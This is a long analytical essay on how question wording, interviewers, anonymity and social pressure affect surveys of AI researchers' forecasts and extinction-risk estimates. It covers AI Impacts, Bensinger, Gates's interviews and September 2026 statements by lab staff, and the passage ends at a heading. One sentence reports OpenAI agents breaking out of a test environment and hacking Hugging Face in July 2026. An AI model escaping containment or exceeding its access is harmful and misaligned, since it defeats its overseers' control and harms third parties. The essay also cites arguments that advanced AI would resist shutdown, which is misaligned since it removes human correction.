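The effect of question form can be measured much better in these data than the effect of mode, because AI Impacts assigned question forms at random. For each milestone, half of the respondents gave the number of years until there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching it (the fixed-probability form). The other half gave the probability of reaching it within 10, 20 and usually 50 years (the fixed-year form). Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves.

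The 17-year and 34-year answers for AI that can do every task correspond to 2040 and 2057, so the combined forecast of 2047 depends on AI Impacts' decision to give both question forms equal weight. The gap between the two forms is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The forms differed in the same direction in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues say they don't know which form is more accurate.

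In-person interviewers tend to ask experts "when?", which is roughly the fixed-probability question with the 10% and 90% levels left out. A web survey can use either fixed-probability or fixed-year questions. A comparison of podcast answers with a fixed-year web survey could therefore easily show a gap of 17 years even if the interviewer had not influenced any answers.

The year-and-probability questions also confused some people. In 2023, 206 of 2,752 respondents gave probabilities that fell over time, as if AI were less likely to reach a milestone within 20 years than within 10. AI Impacts deleted those answers. An interviewer would probably have noticed the mistake and asked again.

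The gap of about 70 years between automating every task and automating every occupation is harder to interpret. AI Impacts asked people about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers before asking about all occupations, and considering these examples may have made full automation seem further off. Based on their testing of the questions, Grace and colleagues suspect that some people thought of physical work only when a question mentioned "occupations", or estimated when companies would adopt AI rather than when AI would be capable of the work.

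A third approach extrapolated from past progress instead of asking for a date. AI Impacts asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level ability their own area had covered since they began working in it. The resulting median was 19 years, close to the 24 years that respondents gave for all tasks and far below the 93 years for all occupations. The occupations question therefore looks like the outlier, though researchers who answered for one narrow area may have overlooked the hard parts of other areas.

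### Four ways to ask about extinction

AI Impacts asked everyone about extremely bad outcomes, and then gave each respondent one of three more specific questions.

| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome (for example extinction), as one of five outcomes adding up to 100% | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
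| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| The same, because humans can't control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |

These results are broadly consistent, and AI Impacts treats them that way, but the estimates in the second and bottom rows can't both be right. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. People often rate a specific story as more probable than a general one that includes it, and naming a cause may have made the catastrophe easier to picture.

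The doubled median makes the change look larger than it is. The median moved from 5% to 10% because the share of people who gave at least 10% rose from 47% to 51%, passing half. Chance could explain that rise.

The figures in the top row are lower than those in the other rows. They should be at least as high, because the question covered bad outcomes besides extinction and respondents had to assume that human-level AI would be built. Respondents had to divide 100 points between five outcomes, two of them good and one neutral, and people who have to fill in every box probably give fewer points to the worst outcome. An interviewer who asked only about doom would not remind them of the other outcomes.

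### Percentages and odds

The largest effect of question form appeared among members of the public, in work connected with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Those who answered as a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave odds in the form "1 in X". According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post critical of the Institute, their answer was lower by a factor of 750,000, or about 1 in 15 million.

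The odds question changed the format and added examples, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Both probably matter. A blank for a percentage encourages people to answer with whole numbers between 0 and 100, and someone who thinks the risk is lower than that of being killed by lightning would have to type something like 0.0003. Using lightning as an example also strongly hints that the answer should be tiny. If the examples had included the chance of a house fire or of losing a war, respondents would presumably have given much higher odds.

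AI Impacts has considered whether its respondents enter 5% when they mean something tiny. In the organization's FAQ, Grace answers that a person who thinks the risk is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would pick 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that many respondents gave 10% or more, and that it would be odd if the 5s really meant zero but the 10s and 50s didn't. These are good arguments against the idea that respondents simply entered the wrong number, but weaker ones against the possibility that "5%" is a way of saying "unlikely, but I can't rule it out", in which case the person has no number in mind.

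Grace also points out that people who have thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines give similar or higher estimates, although familiarity with small probabilities should lower them. But worried people are more likely to think about the subject, so this is weak evidence. The best test would be to ask AI researchers the odds question with and without the examples, but nobody seems to have published one. Researchers' training in probability may protect them from a shift of that size, as Grace and colleagues suggest, but a shift a thousand times smaller would still be enormous.

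### Forecasting other people's opinions

A reported figure can also differ in meaning from the estimate respondents gave. The Institute's panel members read three scenarios for AI in 2030 and estimated what share of the panel would, in 2030, pick each one as the closest match. These shares were then reported as probabilities, including a 23% chance of "rapid" progress, in which AI outdoes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer.

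An expert's own probability for a scenario can differ greatly from the share of the panel she expects to choose it. If she is certain that progress will be moderate but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, she would answer 25% while believing that the chance of rapid progress is zero. After critics raised this, the Institute reworded its report, according to a note on *Introducing LEAP*. The new wording is that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. In a conversation, someone might well have asked the expert what her number meant, but the survey used a web form, and the misreading made it into the published report.

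### Asking for a worry instead of a number

The UCL team, O'Donovan and colleagues, doubted that a probability was the right thing to ask for. They criticise AI Impacts' questions and argue that a few powerful voices steer public debate towards extreme promises and threats. They instead asked researchers an open question about what worries them most about AI, and sorted thousands of written answers by hand after trying automated methods. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% named existential risk. Tech Brew (2025) reports that, in the same survey, 54% see more benefits than risks, 33% see them as about equal, and 9% see more risks.

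A researcher can believe that there is a 10% chance of extinction and still worry most about fake videos, which are already here. The difference between the two surveys' results therefore doesn't show that AI Impacts' respondents were unusually gloomy or that UCL's were hiding something. When AI Impacts had 1,345 people rate how much concern 11 scenarios deserved, 86% thought that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A powerful AI with badly set goals causing a catastrophe ranked seventh by share of extreme concern. So AI Impacts' respondents also put everyday harms first when they were asked about concern rather than the probability of extinction.

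People answering an open question name only what comes to mind, while a list reminds them of the rest. More than 30% of those who rated the least worrying of AI Impacts' 11 scenarios still said it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Interviewers tend to ask open questions and web forms tend to offer lists and boxes, so a naive comparison between the two would make experts look far less worried about extinction in person. The UCL figure also has other problems. The AI Impacts FAQ, written by a rival team, points out that only 4% of the people UCL contacted responded, against 15% for AI Impacts, and that about a fifth of the completed surveys were apparently left out.

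### Who declined

Some researchers objected to AI Impacts' questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he had read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them took a doomer's point of view, and he objected to having to assume that human-level AI will eventually exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions never specified how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the email inviting her to take part, as she does most requests from strangers for more work. She complained that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

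Grace's first reply is that few people dropped out after starting. Of the people who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Even if the 5% who left were the least worried people in the sample, and the least worried 5% of the remainder then skipped the extinction question, the median would still be 5%. This convincingly rules out the idea that people quit when they reached the word "extinction". The completion rate was lower in the 2022 survey, at 73%.

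Another 492 people, about 15% of those who opened the 2023 survey, answered nothing. They could see three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned extinction. Grace notes that the median was 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines, so AI safety enthusiasts can't have produced that figure.

That still leaves the 85% who didn't reply. In the question that everyone answered, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Suppose that a share x of the non-respondents would have done the same. Across everyone AI Impacts reached, the share is then

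0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × x

and it drops below half if x is less than about 49%. The median would have been below 5% if the people who ignored the email were only ten points or so less inclined to worry than those who answered it.

In 2024 AI Impacts asked non-respondents why they had declined. Of the 12 who replied, two mentioned disapproval of what such research leads to. From this, Grace estimates that at most about 10% of non-respondents refuse because of their opinions. If all of that 10% thought the risk was below 5% and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, 53% of the field would still give 5% or more. If the proportion were two in 12, as it was among the replies, 49.8% of the field would. The median of 5% is therefore plausible, but 12 replies are too few to confirm it.

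AI Impacts also compared respondents with non-respondents using public information. People in industry were only 61% as common among the respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average. Researchers in Asia also replied less often. Those who had studied there tended to expect AI sooner and give higher risk estimates, so their lower response rate probably lowered the risk estimates. Comparing job titles can't detect refusals like Dietterich's. He rejected the premise, and a form that asks for a probability gives respondents no way to record that objection. He explained his reasons to a journalist at some length but did not give a number.

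## Do AI researchers say different things in public, in private and anonymously?

Some probably do, since at least one has described doing it. It is unclear how many do, or how much their answers differ, because nobody seems to have published the same researchers' public, private and anonymous estimates. Existing comparisons set one group's public statements against another group's survey answers, so any gap could come from differences between the groups rather than from researchers holding back. On timelines, the public statements gave earlier dates than the surveys, contrary to the usual suspicion that researchers sound calmer in public than they are.

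### Pressure to say less, and pressure to say more

In 2021 Rob Bensinger argued that most of the pressure on researchers' public risk estimates pushes them down. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff are among the most pessimistic people in the field. He wrote that someone who calls the risk small but worth worrying about sounds like a sober scientist, while someone who calls it large sounds like a crackpot announcing doomsday. He thought the same pressure had led scientists and institutions to understate the danger of COVID in early 2020.

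Bensinger also listed reasons to keep quiet that have less to do with reputation. A high risk estimate could cause a panic, which might make companies race harder or governments pass badly designed laws. Some people may worry less about a panic than about being accused of starting one. Anyone whose view is far from the default can also expect requests to explain it, which can put off even people who don't mind criticism.

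Employees of AI companies have further reasons to hold back. Staff who recorded video statements in September 2026 said the laboratories celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution, according to The Jerusalem Post. Many employees also own shares whose value depends on the company's prospects.

But loyalty to an employer doesn't always mean giving a low estimate. Anthropic planned to warn investors in its share offering that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so an employee who estimates the risk at 10% isn't contradicting the company. An employee who gave the same estimate at a firm whose executives dismiss the subject would be publicly disagreeing with them.

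Safety researchers can feel pressure to give high estimates because their work matters only if the danger is real. One participant in the discussion of Bensinger's survey, who had done some AI-related work, listed among their own possible biases that higher estimates made that work seem more important. The direction of the pressure depends on the audience, since an estimate of 1% would need defending in a room of people who have changed careers because of AI risk.

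This affects who speaks as well as what they say. Bensinger pointed out that if the first few people to publish estimates were optimists, other optimists would feel encouraged to publish theirs and pessimists would not. The published estimates of risk could then be too low even if all of them were sincere.

### Why public dates came earlier than survey dates

AI Impacts made the most useful comparison of surveys and public statements, which concerns AI timelines. It used MIRI's collection of predictions about human-level AI to compare statements people had volunteered with surveys of similar groups. The surveys gave dates zero to two decades later. AI Impacts put the typical gap between the medians at roughly a decade, though elsewhere it said less than a decade. It called the comparison rough and non-rigorous, and said it had made no effort to control for most variables.

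Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala also found that surveys gave later dates than statements did, but all their survey data came from 1973, while most of their statements came from recent decades. AI Impacts thought the two groups were too different to compare. It added that the gap would have been larger if Armstrong and Sotala had only used statements made around the time of the survey, because very early predictions tended to be more optimistic.

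AI Impacts (2015) explains the gap mainly by which beliefs get published, so it could exist without anyone changing an answer. People are more likely to announce a belief they think is unusual, which favours both very early and very late dates. Concern about AI favours only early dates, because someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has a more urgent reason to write about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and publishers prefer more alarming books.

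Record-keeping can introduce the same bias. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. MIRI's collection counted Kurzweil's side as a prediction of a date and left out Kapor's. It also contained several predictions of "70 years" from a group whose members had apparently been given three options: within 70 years, much later or never. The collection included only those who chose the first option, so the recorded date depended almost entirely on the year in the question. The collection has since been at least partly corrected.

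In a subtler version described by AI Impacts, ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the rest have no reason to. If each author has the middle of a decade in mind, the ten dates run from 2005 to 2095, with a median of 2050. The five published dates run from 2005 to 2045, with a median of 2025. The published median is therefore 25 years earlier than the median for all ten authors, even though all of them were honest.

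A survey avoids most of these problems because everybody is asked, including people who find the subject dull. But it can still be affected by another problem AI Impacts mentions, that people who are optimistic about progress in AI are more likely to become AI researchers.

A gap of a decade is also smaller than the 17-year difference between the answers to two versions of the same question in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey. People who volunteer a forecast choose their own wording, so differences in wording could account for some or all of the gap. AI Impacts last updated its explanation in 2017, when early dates were still a minority view. It is unclear whether public statements still tend to give earlier dates now that so many researchers expect advanced AI soon.

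### Two surveys of people who work on AI safety

Bensinger wanted to know whether people who worked on the long-term risks of AI publicly gave lower risk estimates than they believed. He sent a short survey to staff at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI, and 44 people replied. Their median estimate was 30% for the chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median was 20% for the chance of the same outcome because of too little technical safety research.

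Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett surveyed a similar but broader community in 2020, and 75 people answered. Their question covered any existential catastrophe due to AI, including deliberate misuse.

| | Bensinger | Carlier, Clarke and Schuett |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 44 | 75 |
| Catastrophe covered | AI systems not doing what their deployers intended | Any existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time |
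| Median | 30% | 10% |
| Mean | 40% | 23% |
| How people answered | Gave any number | Chose from a list |
| MIRI staff, among those who named an employer | 5 of 27 | 1 of 43 |

Carlier and colleagues got a median a third as large as Bensinger's, though their figures should have been higher because their definition includes nearly everything in Bensinger's and more. Respondents to both surveys answered on their own, so an interviewer can't be responsible for the difference.

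Part of the difference comes from MIRI's staff, who gave an average answer of 80% to Bensinger's question and made up a much larger share of his sample than of Carlier and colleagues'. Among the 22 people in Bensinger's sample who named a different employer, the mean was 28%, fairly close to the other survey's 23%, but the median was 26%, against 10%. The means were closer than the medians because Carlier and colleagues' respondents gave some very high answers along with many low ones.

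Bensinger plausibly attributed the many low estimates to the list of answers. Carlier and colleagues offered 33 options, from 0.0001% to 100%, with fourteen below 10% and only two above 90%. A respondent would reasonably take this as a hint that most people give small numbers. The low options also came first, and Bensinger had to scroll down three pages to see any figure as high as 65%, though he didn't think the order mattered much. No one has tested the list against a blank answer box with the same people, so it could explain anywhere from very little to most of the gap.

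Differences in recruitment could also have mattered. Carlier and colleagues looked for people who had taken time to form their own view of existential risk, and they wrote to several policy and research centres that Bensinger left out. Bensinger included more people who build AI. His survey was also much shorter, so it may have attracted people who were busier or less interested in the topic.

#### Were people holding back?

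When Bensinger published the results, one commenter compared them with about 15 earlier estimates and found that his were roughly the fourth highest. Individuals, often at the same organisations, had published most of the earlier estimates. We would expect this pattern if people lower their numbers in public and tell the truth on an anonymous form.

The commenter didn't find this explanation convincing. If it were right, other anonymised surveys should have produced high figures too, but the 2008 Oxford conference poll, a survey by Grace and colleagues, and a survey by Carlier and colleagues had all produced lower figures than Bensinger's later survey. Another participant replied that the 2008 poll was too old to count and that Grace's respondents were machine-learning researchers, who reason differently about the subject. If both are set aside, the survey by Carlier and colleagues still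 counts against the explanation.

The same participant also replied that people who know less about a subject tend to adopt what they take to be the expert consensus. If experts have been understating their estimates in public, others will sincerely repeat those estimates, even on an anonymous form. Anonymity would then remove the pressure on the person answering, but not the effect of earlier pressure on the people they learned from. This could be true, but it makes the theory very hard to refute, because both high and low anonymous figures would fit it.

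The best evidence that anyone adjusts their answers to suit the listener comes from the commenter who had compared the 15 estimates. When talking to people who seemed likely to be put off by high probabilities of transformative AI within ten years, the commenter unintentionally gave uncharacteristically low numbers, and noticed only after two conversations. The commenter had also felt uneasy about entering 65% in the 2020 survey, expecting reputable colleagues to give only 10%, but entered it anyway. One person's recollection of giving lower numbers in conversation than on a form is weak evidence, but it fits what Pew and others found about the public's behaviour on the phone.

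Anonymous respondents also still know who is running the survey. Bensinger's respondents knew that he worked at MIRI and thought the risk was high. Some may have followed the online discussion that prompted the survey, in which he suggested that people were understating their estimates. He acknowledged that this might have anchored his respondents or made them want to please him. His results could therefore be too high for the same reason that public statements could be too low, and the true figure for this community might lie in between.

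### September 2026: researchers put their names to a number

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. In a follow-up post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he heard the same people express fear in private. According to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026), he later told the BBC that staff still at Anthropic were frightened too.

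Someone who had worked at two of the leading laboratories was describing the same difference between public and private speech that Bensinger had suspected. Colleagues and other researchers responded within days, and some gave a figure.

| Researcher | Position | Setting | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Leads alignment science at Anthropic | Reply on X | Over 10% within a decade |
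| Geoffrey Hinton | Pioneer of neural networks | BBC television | Called 10% a reasonable estimate |
| Neel Nanda | Research scientist at Google DeepMind | Video for a campaign | At least 10% |
| Jason Wolfe | OpenAI technical staff | Post on X | Doesn't know his probability of extinction |
| Anna Wang | Anthropic technical staff | Post on X | No figure; said the worry is common among peers |
| Paul Christiano | Longstanding AI safety researcher | Public statement | No figure; "meaningful risk" of losing control very soon |

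Nanda's video came from Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit that collected testimony from current and former lab staff and put it online later that month. Christiano's remark appears in Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

Hubinger's reply is the most informative. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that he was still employed at Anthropic and was speaking on the record. She also calls the remark unprompted, which isn't quite right, because he was answering a colleague whose post was already spreading fast. That post included the claim about softened language. Hubinger began by saying that Coxon was correct, but he confirmed only that people at the company believe AI could kill everyone. He didn't say that he or anyone else had been giving journalists a milder version.

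Zeteo asked what had taken these researchers so long, as if they had known about the danger and kept it to themselves. There is some truth in this. Some people who had said little to a mass audience seem to have been ready to speak once a colleague had gone first, which suggests that they had kept quiet because of what they stood to lose. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters, in the story that The Jerusalem Post carried, that it was up to him and the rest of the field "to be direct", which suggests he thought they hadn't always been.

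But many AI researchers had already put the risk at 10% or more. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 47% of the researchers who answered the general extinction question gave at least 10%, under a promise that the published results wouldn't identify them. Hubinger's estimate is stronger than most of theirs because it has a ten-year deadline. The new information in September was the names and employers.

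Some prominent people in AI had already discussed the risk publicly. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Christiano's estimate was among the public figures that commenters compared with Bensinger's results in 2021. Coxon told Axios that serious industry leaders were already on record about the potential for human extinction, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. This is slightly at odds with his claim that senior people soften their language, but both can be true, since a person can sign a general warning and still avoid saying "10%" or "within a decade" to a reporter.

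Some researchers may also have changed their minds. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and models had improved sharply since late 2025. Chivers presents Christiano's remark as what he sees "now". Someone who put the risk at 3% in 2024 and 12% in September 2026 could have been honest both times. Only a record of what that person said privately in 2024 could show whether they had changed their mind or had been understating their view in public.

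Counting the replies doesn't show how many researchers agree with Coxon, because those who do had much more reason to post. Suppose an AI company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 400 put the risk at 10% or more. If 2% of those 400 post about it and 0.2% of the others do, there will be eight worried posts and about one calm one. A newspaper could collect the eight in good faith, and its readers would think the company's researchers were nearly unanimous. Zeteo set out to list people who were sounding the alarm, so it would have left out the calm post anyway.

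After a post with over 100 million views, agreeing may also have become the approved response in some circles. A safety researcher who said nothing that week might have looked evasive. The post could have freed some people from pressure not to agree and put others under pressure to agree, and the posts don't show which happened to whom.

Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising its value, as he pointed out to Mills. He still owns shares in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares makes it harder to dismiss his own fear as marketing, but we can infer little from it about how accurately he reports what other people told him in private.

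### When the employer asks

Outsiders run most expert surveys, but in August 2026 Anthropic polled its own staff. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports the results beside a survey of American adults. The two groups answered mostly the same questions about what AI can do and how it will change work. The staff poll didn't ask about catastrophe, so it can't show whether employees would tell their company the sort of thing that Hubinger said on X a month later.

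The staff expected faster AI progress than Americans in general did. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half thought that by 2030 AI could do at least 80% of their current work, compared with 5% of American workers.

Staff have reason to know more, since they build and use the most advanced models every day. But they may also think the company wants them to believe in the product, and many of them will be richer if the optimistic answer is right. Without a second poll of the same staff by an outsider, there is no way to tell how much their answers reflect knowledge and how much they reflect these incentives.

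The two groups gave similar answers about what AI can already do. This counts against simple flattery, because people who wanted to praise the company's products would presumably have overrated current ones too. But if employees exaggerate, it would be safest to do so in forecasts for 2030, which nobody can check yet, than in claims about current models.

The polls also differed in ways unrelated to loyalty. A Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), explains that the adults could answer "don't know" and that 12% to 21% did, depending on the question. The researchers left those people out of the percentages. The 1,334 staff who took part could skip a question but could not answer "don't know". Staff without an opinion may have guessed.

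A shortage of "don't know" answers can't explain much of the gap. Suppose that 21% of staff had no idea whether AI would make a Nobel-level discovery and all of them guessed yes. Removing them would leave 70 out of every 79 people saying yes, or 89% instead of 91%. The shortage is a bigger problem for questions with a median near the middle of the scale, or for a probability of extinction, where a guess of 50% by someone with no view could move the average a lot.

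If an AI company polled its staff about extinction, they would know that the company, and its investors and regulators once the results got out, would learn how many employees think they are building something that could kill everyone. Even on an anonymous form, some would lower their number to protect the company and others would raise it in the hope of slowing the company down, because they would be trying to influence the published average.

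### Guessing what colleagues think

People who adjust their answers to fit in with colleagues may be wrong about what those colleagues believe. In spring 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues asked researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, for their own opinions and for the share of the field that would agree. Respondents guessed that 47% would agree that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, but 17% did.

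The survey was conducted months before the release of ChatGPT, and opinion has moved since. A confident minority with large computing budgets and heavy publicity seems to have convinced most researchers that they were outnumbered. In the same survey, 36% thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. A researcher with this worry in 2022 could easily have believed that nobody else in the department shared it.

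Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked a similar pair of questions about a more unusual topic in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. In May 2024 they surveyed 582 AI researchers on whether AI systems would ever have experiences of their own, such as seeing something or feeling pain. Like AI risk, this is an uncertain future event for which few people have a settled estimate, and a researcher who takes it seriously might expect others to find that odd.

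Half of the researchers estimated the probability that such a system would exist by 2034. Their median answer was 25%, but when asked what the median researcher would say, they typically guessed 50%. They thought their colleagues were much more convinced than they were, which is the opposite of what one would expect if everyone privately believed in machine experience but feared ridicule.

The other half gave the year by which the probability would reach 50%. Their median answer was 2050, and their typical guess about their colleagues was also 2050. So whether AI researchers misjudged one another depended on how Dreksler and colleagues asked the question, and the team says it can't tell whether the error came from the question format or the topic.

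American adults who answered the first version also guessed 50% for the AI researchers, and the researchers guessed 50% for the public, whose real median was 30%. All three guesses were exactly the middle of the scale. Many of these people may have chosen 50% because they had no idea, in which case the result is weaker evidence of how researchers see their field than of what people enter when they don't know. The same thing could happen with a question about colleagues' estimates of extinction risk.

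Coxon's and Wang's remarks are also claims about what their colleagues think. Both had heard those colleagues talk, so their claims are better informed than a stranger's guess. But neither would have heard from everyone, and the colleagues who bring up human extinction are likely to be the ones who worry about it. People who are worried also tend to talk to each other.

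## Do interviews and group discussions change experts' estimates as well as record them?

Interviews can change what AI researchers think. In the largest set of interviews on AI risk, about half of those who answered a follow-up months later said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs. We know much less about how much conversations change estimates of probabilities or dates, because interviewers have rarely asked for these estimates both before and after. When organisers asked the same experts for estimates repeatedly during long debates, the estimates changed very little.

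An estimate that changes this way can be perfectly sincere, unlike one that an expert shades to please the interviewer.

### Ninety-seven conversations

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to two major machine-learning conferences and found the other five through informal recommendations. The invitation offered payment for talking about how researchers see AI and its future and didn't mention AI safety. Few people replied, which Gates thinks biased the sample towards friendly people. Friendly people may be quicker to agree with an interviewer.

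In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates describes the conversations, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates presented arguments for worrying about advanced AI and then discussed them with the researcher. Two of the arguments were that highly intelligent systems won't pursue exactly what their designers intended and that they will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. The researchers said whether each argument seemed valid, when they expected AI that could replace all human jobs, and whether they would work on making AI safe.

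Some people seem to have changed their estimates during the conversation. Thirty said at some point that AI of this kind would never arrive, but nine of them also estimated when it might. Two said within 50 years, three said 50 to 200 years, and four said more than 200. In the four of these transcripts that were checked, the estimate came after the "never". Several other people endorsed more than one period, so the shares for the periods add up to 118%. A form with a single box would have recorded only one answer from each person, presumably the first that came to mind.

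Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of those who replied, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. During the interviews, nobody in that 15% had expressed interest in research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend.

Gates also asked 58 people during the interview whether they had changed their mind about anything, and 24 (41%) said yes. That share is too high for the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unconvinced or frustrated. If none of the other 39 had changed their minds, the share of all 97 would be 25%.

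People who said yes during the interview were more likely to report a lasting effect months later, with a correlation of 0.49. Gates takes this as a sign that the first answer is meaningful. That may be right, but a polite person would also say yes both times, since the same interviewer asked both questions and knew who was answering. People also weren't asked in the follow-up which way their beliefs had changed. A researcher could truthfully say yes after finding the arguments weaker than expected, or after simply learning what AI alignment was, since 59% had never heard of it before.

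None of the main questions asked for a probability of extinction, so the interviews can't show how many percentage points a conversation adds to or subtracts from that estimate. The interviews were also meant partly as outreach. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, which covers 11 of the interviews, recommends them to readers who want to do their own outreach to AI researchers. An ordinary survey interviewer tries to stay neutral and would probably change fewer minds.

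### Twenty-five interviews without a written comparison

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of the 182 researchers invited, held in August and September 2025. The 25 were mostly from leading AI companies and universities, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, largely because it could speed up all the others.

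The interviewer defined key terms as they came up. An "intelligence explosion" meant AI building better AI, which would do the same even faster, until the process no longer needed human help. These definitions should have prevented some of the misunderstandings that affect web surveys, where people may interpret the same word differently. But a definition can also influence the answer. The script's definition added that the growth would go "beyond our comprehension", so anyone who heard it was picturing an alarming case before answering.

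The order of the questions may have mattered too. Participants first discussed how AI would speed up research, whether they had read *AI 2027* (a scenario in which automated research leads to superhuman AI within a year), and whether they expected an intelligence explosion. The interviewer did not raise the risks until the tenth of 14 questions, and then asked how worried participants were about this risk compared with others. By then they had spent much of the hour on one danger and had hardly discussed any others.

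An interview study with no written comparison group can't distinguish between several explanations for the 20 out of 25. The participants may have held this view before they accepted the invitation, since Field and colleagues looked for people who had written about self-improving AI or attended workshops on related topics. The conversation may have persuaded some of them, or they may have gone along with the interviewer's obvious interest. Perhaps most AI researchers would give the same answer on a written form. Field appears to have done all the interviews, so there is no way to estimate interviewer variance.

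The participants also didn't choose from set answers. Field alone developed the categories for analysing what they said, and the language model Claude sorted the transcripts into positions for the charts, so a different reader could have reached a different count, such as 17 or 22.

The study is better evidence of why researchers hold their views, because learning their reasons doesn't require a comparison group. Fifteen participants distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Few web forms would have brought out that distinction. Comparisons within the study are also more trustworthy than the totals. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Everyone had much the same interview, so the interview probably didn't create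 all of that difference, though 25 people are too few to measure it well.

### An audience that answered twice

The Harvard book event in March 2026 had the "before" answers that both interview studies lacked. Nate Soares, the book's co-author, gave a 13-minute talk, then spent about 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took audience questions. About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 of them.

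The median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, if each range of answers counts as its midpoint. This exaggerates the shift, because the median could only move from one 20-point range to another. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and six moved down. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| How much they had heard about the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average shift in points |
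|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the arguments. The expert row is weak evidence that experts can't be persuaded, because even if the ten experts had been as likely to move up as the people who had heard a great deal, there would have been about an 8% chance that none did. The event does show fairly clearly that people who know the arguments well move less than newcomers.

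Even that pattern may be partly an illusion, because Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. People whose estimates hadn't changed might have been more inclined to say they already knew the material, while those whose estimates had just risen sharply might have said they had known very little.

The shift could also be partly a demand effect, because the audience could easily guess what the organisers hoped to find. The organisers told the audience that they would compare answers from before and after, then asked the same questions again right after Soares made his case.

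Anonymous polling removes people's fear that someone will hold their answers against them. But it doesn't hide what the organisers hope for, and people may still want to help a speaker they liked or to think of themselves as open to argument. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that anonymity reduces the social pressure without eliminating it.

They also found that people's average confidence in their estimates rose from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, and that those who raised their estimates tended to gain the most confidence. They take this as a sign that people really changed their beliefs. That is plausible, but people could also have raised both answers to please the speaker. Nobody answered twice without hearing the talk, so the results can't distinguish persuasion from politeness, or either from the changes people make when they answer any question a second time.

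Many published estimates of AI risk were recorded only after a discussion. If a podcast host talks with a guest for an hour about how AI could kill everyone before asking for a number, the host doesn't learn what the guest would have said at the start.

### Four months of debate

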